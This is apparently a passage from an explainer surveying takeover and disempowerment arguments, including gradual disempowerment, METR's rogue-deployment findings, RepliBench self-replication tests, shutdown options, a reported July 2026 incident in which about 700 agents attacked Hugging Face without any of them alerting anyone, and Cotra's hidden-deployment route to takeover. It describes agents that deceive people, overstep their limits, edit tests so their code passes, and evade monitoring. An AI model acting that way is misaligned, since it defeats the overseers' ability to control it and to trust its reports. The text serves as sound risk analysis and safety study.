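Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could permanently lose their influence over society through a long series of ordinary decisions, even if no AI system ever tried to seize power. In that case, there might be no hostile mind to switch off. David Krueger, a co-author, later compared AI swarms to a beehive with a single mind, but the paper's argument doesn't depend on such a mind.

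Kulveit and colleagues' argument relies on the dependence of institutions on people. They argue that economies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well partly because people vote, go on strike and choose what to buy, but also because these systems cannot function without people. About 60 percent of American national income pays for labor, and consumer spending makes up about 70 percent of the economy. If AI did the work, companies would no longer need workers, and people without wages would have less to spend. A company that insisted on keeping people in charge could lose to competitors that didn't.

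Governments need people too, as taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and soldiers can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government that relies on taxes from AI companies to one that relies on oil revenue. Oil-funded governments tend to pay less attention to their citizens because they need less from them.

Similarly, an ideology that ruins everyone who believes it eventually runs out of believers, but one that spreads among AI systems might not. A small example of such spread is "Sydney", the moody and sometimes hostile personality that Microsoft's chatbot displayed in 2023. People wrote about it online, developers trained later models on those accounts, and other companies' models could then adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting.

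The obvious remedies can move the problem elsewhere. If a government taxes AI and gives everyone an income, people can still buy food, but they depend on a government that no longer depends on them. Kulveit and colleagues describe two outcomes. In the milder one, people live comfortably but have little say in what happens. In the worse one, people struggle to meet basic needs in a booming economy because AI companies outbid them for land and energy.

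*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) explains why a loss of control to computers could be hard to notice. No central authority decides how much control humanity gives away. Each bank, school and ministry delegates for its own reasons, often good ones, and nobody tracks the total. But *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely hand over decisions while keeping the means to take them back. They are permanently disempowered only if they lose both their influence and any realistic way to recover it.

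### Who would lose control

In *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, the argument's main critic asks why company owners would lose power along with their workers. If machines earn no wages, all income goes to the people who own capital. Even if machines did earn wages, governments could tax them. The critic also doubts that the leaders of the United States, China and a few AI companies would compete until they had all lost control. They are few, and honest AI advisers could warn them before that happened.

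The critic concludes that the convincing versions of gradual disempowerment are really cases where AI systems have the wrong goals or a few people end up with nearly all the power. The critic guesses that either of these is about ten times as likely as a future in which all humans lose power even though developers have learned to give AI the right goals. People would also have time to respond, because the process is slow.

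In *Also very rough response*, a defender of the argument replies that the critic's conclusion holds only if having the "right goals" means carrying out something like the considered wishes of humanity as a whole. An AI system that does what its developer wants, and is not egregiously bad at settling conflicts between those wants, could still take part in gradual disempowerment. The defender also doubts that people could protect themselves just by owning shares in everything.

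The critic's own attempt to improve the argument is fairly persuasive. Customers may prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks, so companies would sell more of these systems. Most people wouldn't buy honest advice, even though it would still be available.

The disagreement may make little difference to anybody who doesn't own an AI company. The critic expects most people to lose influence to a small group of owners and officials, similar to the elite Kaczynski predicted.

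Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different criticism, that people in these scenarios slide towards disaster without resisting. English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers did the same in the 1830s, and screenwriters went on strike over AI in 2023. Jedlička expects similar movements to slow or redirect the spread of AI, with different results in the United States, China and the European Union. Just as a rumor can ruin a healthy bank, fear of a coming singularity could cause a social upheaval before any machine was capable of causing one.

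Jedlička is right that a future without resistance is implausible, but resistance can fail. The machine breakers, for example, did not stop the power loom. Strikes have worked best when employers needed the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues worry about what happens when employers don't need them.

### Machines depend on people too

A network of computers needs electricity, chips, cooling and repairs, and people supply all of these. A network that wanted to survive would therefore have a strong reason to look after those people. As of 2026, this is a good argument against the idea that a network mind could simply get rid of humanity.

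*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) uses a bargaining model to work out how long such protection would last. In the model, AI systems and people are two parties dividing a fixed supply of resources. Suppose the AI doesn't care about people at all and could produce 60 percent of its output without them. Their help is worth the other 40 percent, so the AI would give up at most 40 percent of the resources to get it. If people need 25 percent of the resources to live as well as they did before AI, both sides can gain from a deal.

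If the AI learns to produce 80 percent of its output alone, human help adds only 20 percent, and no deal can give people the 25 percent they need. Better technology might let people live equally well on 10 percent. A deal would then remain possible until the AI could produce 90 percent alone. Once the AI needs no help, trade cannot protect people, however little they need.

Even if a deal between people and an AI is possible, it may be bad for the people. If the AI is a strong bargainer and people would lose a lot from a breakdown in cooperation, the AI can pay them just enough to keep them working, which may leave them worse off than before AI existed.

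People also have leverage if they can harm the AI, for instance by switching it off. In the model, this can make up for some of the leverage they lose when the AI stops needing their work. But a threat to switch off the network is less believable if the people making it would lose their own water supply.

Some biological partnerships have ended when one side stopped needing the other. Mohseni cites *Monocercomonoides*, a single-celled organism that lost its mitochondrion, the part of a cell that usually supplies energy, after acquiring another way to do an essential job. Similarly, the number of horses and mules in the United States fell sharply after farmers bought tractors.

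Mohseni assumes without proof that AI will need people less as it becomes more capable. New kinds of work might keep people useful. Even if an AI no longer needed people, it might leave them alone if it had no use for their land, energy or materials.

Even today, the mutual dependence of people and networked computers protects people only if the network plans ahead. In 2010, trading programs that depended on a working stock market nearly wrecked it because none of them had a rule about keeping it running.

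The protection also doesn't cover everybody equally. In Mohseni's model, people who supply something the AI needs gain no protection if the AI can get the same thing from somebody else. The few companies that can make the most advanced chips would have a lot of leverage over a network that needed more of those chips, while a data center's cleaners would have almost none.

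## Whether a network of machines could take power

To take over, a capable and hostile network would have to stay united and keep people from noticing or stopping it. It would also need electricity, chips and repairs, and have to defeat both people and other AI systems. Failing at any of these could end the attempt.

### From intelligence to power

Kevin Warwick, a British professor of cybernetics, argued in *March of the Machines* (1997) that machines would become more intelligent than people and that machine rule was therefore all but inevitable. He expected companies to automate to save money and rival armies to give their robots more and more independence. In his view, the machines didn't need to start with a wish to rule. Among machines that could modify themselves, those that drifted towards a "will to survive" would be harder to switch off.

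That last step is an argument from selection, and it works only if people often try to switch machines off and fail. Warwick's forecasts have also proved poor. The blurb of the 1997 edition predicted robots with the brain power of cats within five years. Reviewing the book, John Durant noticed a passage in which Deep Blue deliberately lets Garry Kasparov win a chess match, and wondered how seriously to take it. He thought machines were expressions of human power, because people use them and not the other way round.

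Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired*, denied that machines were on course to become superhuman. In *The Myth of a Superhuman AI* (2017), he argued that intelligence consists of many separate abilities, not a single scale on which machines could overtake people. A squirrel that remembers where it buried thousands of acorns is better than most people at one of those abilities. Kelly also thought that solving hard problems requires experiments as well as thought, and that experiments on cells and bodies can go only as fast as those respond. Pinker similarly argues that any intelligent system is good at some problems and bad at others, and that it can learn about the world only by observation and experiment.

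The blogger Scott Alexander, in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replies that GPT-6 is more intelligent than GPT-3 in any ordinary sense of the word. He expects later models to keep getting more intelligent until one surpasses people. This answers the complaint about ladders fairly well, but not the one about experiments. A network might design a new weapon in an afternoon and then need months of testing to find out why it doesn't work. Taking power may not require new knowledge, though, since many human coups have succeeded with rifles and a radio station.

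### Staying united

The engineer Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that very capable AI need not take the form of one agent. Customers want specific services, such as a translation, a diagnosis or a design for a bridge. Developers can provide each service with a system that has a limited task and budget and stops when it has finished. They can even divide the work of improving AI into services like these, and the services never have to merge into one agent.

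Drexler also thought people could keep such systems from colluding. An engineer can give the same problem to several systems with different designs and training, have others criticize the answers, and keep them all from sharing memories. Any collusion would then be fragile, because a single system could expose it.

A large group of agents is less likely to keep a secret than a small one if each agent decides independently whether to tell a human. If each of *n* agents has a chance *q* of telling, the chance that none does is (1 − q)ⁿ. With 700 agents and a 0.5 percent chance for each, that is 0.995⁷⁰⁰, or about 3 percent. The formula doesn't apply to copies of one model, because they are not independent, and whatever keeps one silent will probably keep the others silent too. When about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the investigators found none that alerted anybody.

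Those agents also shared a message board and most of their training, both of which Drexler would have avoided. So the incident shows what can happen without his precautions, and doesn't refute them. A bigger problem for his proposal is that customers want agents that remember earlier work, run for days and cooperate with other agents.

Agents can also come into conflict with one another. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 472*, describes a Google DeepMind experiment in which 100 agents working on mathematics problems took on specialized roles and split into cheaters and non-cheaters. A takeover would probably take much longer than working on a set of mathematics problems and give the agents many more reasons to split. But it might not need all of them, since the July attack continued even though some agents refused to join it or withdrew from parts of it.

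### Going unnoticed

The best evidence on whether agents could act without their developer's knowledge comes from METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026, which METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarizes. METR examined whether the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI could create a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running on their own without any human's knowledge or permission. It studied the models themselves and private information about how the companies used them.

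METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a very small rogue deployment. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down a high priority.

When progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks, but they did much worse when a task required strategic judgment or a good model of an opponent. METR found that the companies' monitoring caught many harmful actions but varied in quality and would not always catch deliberate evasion.

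On hard tasks, agents routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish, or to look as if they had finished. But METR knew of no case outside artificial tests in which agents had taken extreme steps to gain long-term power. Their cheating on tasks may not be a sign that they plan to take power.

METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months. In reaching its conclusion, it also assumed an active investigation, but a company investigates only if it suspects something. OpenAI was slow to suspect its own agents in July, even though the agents had made little effort to hide from people.

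Outsiders also depend on the companies for information. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its premises and researchers. Anthropic still decides whether they get this access, and they have far less independence than bank examiners.

### "Just unplug it"

The most common reply to fears of a takeover is that somebody can always unplug the machines. How well that would work depends on what they would have to unplug.

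If an AI system runs on a single server, anyone in the room can switch it off, and however intelligent it is, it can't run without electricity. The system could survive only by persuading that person not to switch it off or by getting a copy out beforehand. The weights of a leading model are small enough to move. At one gigabit a second, a two-terabyte file takes about four and a half hours to copy (2 × 10¹² bytes × 8 ÷ 10⁹ = 16,000 seconds). The copy would then need enough specialized chips on another machine, which would also have an owner.

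In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published RepliBench, a set of tests of the skills a model would need to copy itself to other computers: obtaining money and computing power, getting hold of a model's weights, installing them elsewhere and continuing to run there. The best of the five models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50 percent on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks when it had ten attempts at each task. The models could rent machines from cloud companies, but they struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would last.

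By the end of 2025, two newer models had success rates above 60 percent on the Institute's self-replication tests. The Institute still thought a real attempt was unlikely to succeed, and it had seen no model try to copy itself spontaneously. Developers have since released several generations of more capable models, so these results are a poor guide to what the best models of late 2026 could do.

A company's data center is harder to switch off because operators install batteries and generators to keep the machines running through a power cut, and cloud software can move work to another site when one fails. An operator would normally shut the servers down by command, which works unless the agents control the software that carries out commands. Even then, technicians could disconnect the power by hand.

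The company at least has the authority to do it, because it governs every agent in the building. But Tomašev and colleagues point out that stopping one agent does not stop the jobs it has passed to others, so overseers also need a reliable record of every delegated task.

The company's off switch would be much less useful if someone stole the system, because the stolen copy would keep running even after the company turned off every server it owned. Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026) describes an interview in which Christiano, an AI researcher, warned that if a company built a very powerful system and then delayed its release for safety reasons, there was a good chance that somebody would leak or steal it.

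The whole internet has no single off switch, because it consists of tens of thousands of networks that different organizations run. Governments can cut off a country, as Egypt's did for about five days in 2011, but this disconnects the machines without turning them off. A network mind whose parts relied on constant messages would probably stop working as a single mind. Each data center would keep running whatever agents it held, though, and the engineers trying to deal with them would be without email.

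The leading AI models run on specialized chips, most of which are in large data centers with known owners. Governments could order those data centers to shut down and leave the rest of the internet running. They would have to cooperate, because no government can close a data center in another country.

This option could disappear if dangerous systems came to need far fewer chips. If the number needed fell by two-thirds every year, a system that needed 1,000 chips at the start would need about four after five years, and inspectors could not search every place that had four.

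### Electricity, chips and repairs

A network that survived its first week would still need supplies for years. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the work stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, about once every three hours. Software handled nearly all of these interruptions, and staff had to do significant manual work only three times, but software cannot replace a burned-out chip. New chips come from a handful of factories, which all depend on one Dutch company, ASML, for the machines that print the finest circuits. Robots in 2026 could not run that supply chain without people.

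This dependence would make a sudden attack on humanity self-defeating, but it is less of an obstacle to a takeover, because rulers usually rely on other people's labor. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators of the July attack, describes a route to takeover in which people supply everything the agents need. The agents start a hidden deployment inside an AI company, and the company goes on buying chips, paying the electricity bill and hiring technicians because it believes all its agents are working for it.

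On that route, the network has to hide from people, or bribe or threaten them, for as long as it depends on them. Any technician who notices something odd could expose it, and building enough robots to replace the technicians would be hard to hide.

### Prevailing over people

In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that AI systems could have the advantage over people in hacking, politics and persuasion, drones and robots, and new weapons. He expects that automating AI research will lead, perhaps soon, to billions of agents that think much faster than people and are better than the best humans at almost everything. If companies built AI as fast and as easily as they could, he thinks the chance of a takeover would be roughly even.

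According to Patel, Christiano gives a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. Christiano helped invent the method of training models on human preferences that made ChatGPT possible, later led safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, though he speaks only for himself. His figure is a judgment rather than a calculation, and it assumes a world that takes few precautions. It also covers only whether such a system could exist, and a system with that power might not try to overthrow anybody.

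Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject this view of AI. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity and expect it to change society over decades. A new method has little effect until companies turn it into products, customers learn to use them, and organizations rearrange their work. American factories took about 40 years to get much benefit from electric power because their owners first had to redesign the buildings.

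Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish capability from power. A system that could run a bank has no power over the bank until somebody gives it access, and people can grant that access gradually, limit it or insist on approving each payment. Developers don't have to make a system's goals perfect if they can control what it is able to do. Their view that carelessness is bad for business has some support in the self-driving industry, where Uber and Cruise gave up their robotaxi programs after serious accidents, while the more cautious Waymo expanded.

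It is unclear how much protection slow adoption gives. Alexander estimates in *My AI Opinions* that once AI can do 90 percent of office jobs, there is a 25 percent chance that it will actually be doing half of them within three years and a 50 percent chance within ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread in a comparable way, and AI has so far spread faster in nearly every respect.

Slow adoption also protects some organizations better than others. A hospital may spend years deciding whether to trust an AI agent, but an AI company gives its own agents work as soon as they can do it. In July, OpenAI's agents reached another company's servers before any customer could buy the main model involved. Cotra's route starts inside an AI company and ends with governments and armies that depend on the company's systems. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against the end of that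 route, because an agent that controls a software company does not yet control a country, and armies are slow to buy even ordinary software.

### Prevailing over rival AI systems

A network would also have to deal with AI systems that were not part of it. In a 2000 discussion of Warwick's book, the physiologists V. I. Medvedev and A. A. Aldasheva suggested that if machines rebelled, people could use other machines against them. They thought the occasional bad machine would be no worse a problem than the occasional human maniac.

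The computer scientist Boaz Barak has proposed a more developed version, in which people keep control by using AI to monitor AI and by keeping systems with the right goals ahead of systems with the wrong ones. The systems with the wrong goals would then never become strong enough to endanger the world. Barak thinks the current path will not achieve this. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz objects that the plan needs a cap on the pace of progress and that Barak knows no good way to set or enforce one.

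The plan also works badly if the guards and the intruders are copies of the same model. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tended to adopt the agents' point of view when it read the July transcripts. Systems from rival companies should make better guards, as Drexler's argument about diversity suggests, but companies may be reluctant to let a competitor's model read their internal records.

### How close the July incident came

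After the investigation, Cotra wrote that the July incident felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". She was comparing it with the cheating researchers knew about six months earlier, such as a single agent editing a test so that its code would pass, not estimating the probability of a takeover. The July agents had gone much further in scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness. She thought another jump of the same size could produce agents that tried very hard to keep a hidden deployment running inside an AI company.

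From there, she suggested, the agents could recruit newer and more capable models and weaken the company's security from within. The company would hand over more of its work until the agents effectively controlled both the company and the development of future AI. By then governments and armies might depend so completely on the company's systems that the agents could seize power by force. Cotra expected leading agents to be capable of the first step, the hidden deployment, within about six months. After some readers took this as a forecast of a takeover within six months, she added an explanation to the essay.

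One reader listed ways AI systems might defeat humanity, including engineered diseases, nuclear weapons and a robot uprising, but doubted that most of them would be available so soon. Another wondered whether "rogue" was the right word for agents that were just trying very hard to finish their task. A third asked why OpenAI had not tested the agents on isolated machines. That question is sensible for the test but less helpful for agents whose job requires the internet.

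Christiano agrees with Cotra that the incident followed almost the same course as an attempted takeover would. The main differences he names are that the agents did not treat humans as obstacles to overcome and had no ambition to take over completely. These differences are large. The agents had shown that they could organize and break into computers, but it is strange to call them halfway to a takeover when they had no wish to take over. Cotra's measure makes sense if such ambitions are likely to appear as developers train agents to persist and cooperate on longer tasks. If they are not, the July agents could have become much more skilled without getting any closer to a takeover.

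By November, Cotra was warning that AI systems that had been through a feedback loop of self-improvement could "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Mother Jones describes the idea of an overthrow within six months as an outlier even among people who worry about AI takeover. Most of them expect the extreme risks to be a few years away, and critics still dispute many of their premises. The magazine also notes that this community is small and that Cotra and Christiano are married to each other. Their agreement is therefore slightly weaker evidence than agreement between two experts who had never met.

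### Safeguards for a patchwork AGI

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "patchwork AGI" (artificial general intelligence) for general intelligence that might first appear in a group of agents. They argue that making each agent safe would not be enough, and propose safeguards for the market in which agents hire one another.

The market would operate inside a sandbox, an environment that agents can leave only through gates that people control. An agent would get outside data through an approved channel, and a person would check its payments or messages before they took effect. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025), a related Google DeepMind paper, classifies such economies by whether somebody designed them and how easily activity crosses their boundaries. The present course leads to an economy that nobody designed, with hardly any boundary.

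Internal walls would separate different kinds of work. For example, an agent that runs code would have to request private files through a slow, monitored gateway instead of directly asking an agent with access to them. The market would also have circuit breakers like the one that halted the flash crash. If a group of agents suddenly began trading very fast or buying up computing power, the breaker would first raise their costs or slow them down. In the worst case, it would pause everything except essential work until overseers had found the cause.

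To detect a patchwork AGI, monitoring software would map which agents deal with each other and look for a cluster that was becoming tightly connected, gathering resources and solving problems it recently couldn't. The map would be hard to keep up to date, because agents can copy themselves, disappear and return under another name. Coordination may also be hard to spot, since its signs in Riedl's number-guessing experiment were too faint to detect reliably in any one group.

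To make agents accountable, each one would carry a cryptographic identity tied to a legal owner, as would any agent it created. A log that nobody could alter would record each agent's decisions. Before taking a risky job, an agent would have to put down a deposit, which it would lose if an independent overseer found it had acted maliciously or carelessly. When no single agent was responsible for some harm, courts could borrow from company law, which holds a firm liable as one body.

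Tomašev and colleagues think a group of agents could be easier to govern than a single superintelligence, because overseers can monitor messages between agents more easily than they can interpret one machine's internal processing. But overseers can only monitor messages they know about. The July agents improvised a message board outside any market, so rules about transactions would not have covered it.

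The paper acknowledges other weaknesses. Agents are valuable because they affect the real world, so every gate that makes the sandbox useful is also a possible way out. A capable group of agents could send its human checkers more requests than they could read, or manipulate them. Safety checks are expensive and slow, which puts careful agents at a disadvantage unless customers will pay extra for certified ones. A powerful company or the patchwork AGI itself could capture the central machinery of the market, then disable the safeguards or use them as weapons. Many of the measures are not yet fully developed.

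Even a finished system would govern only the agents registered in it, and Reid and colleagues point out that an organization's own controls do not reach the rest. The owner of an honest shopping agent might register it to win customers' trust, but someone running a stolen copy of a powerful model would have good reason not to register it.
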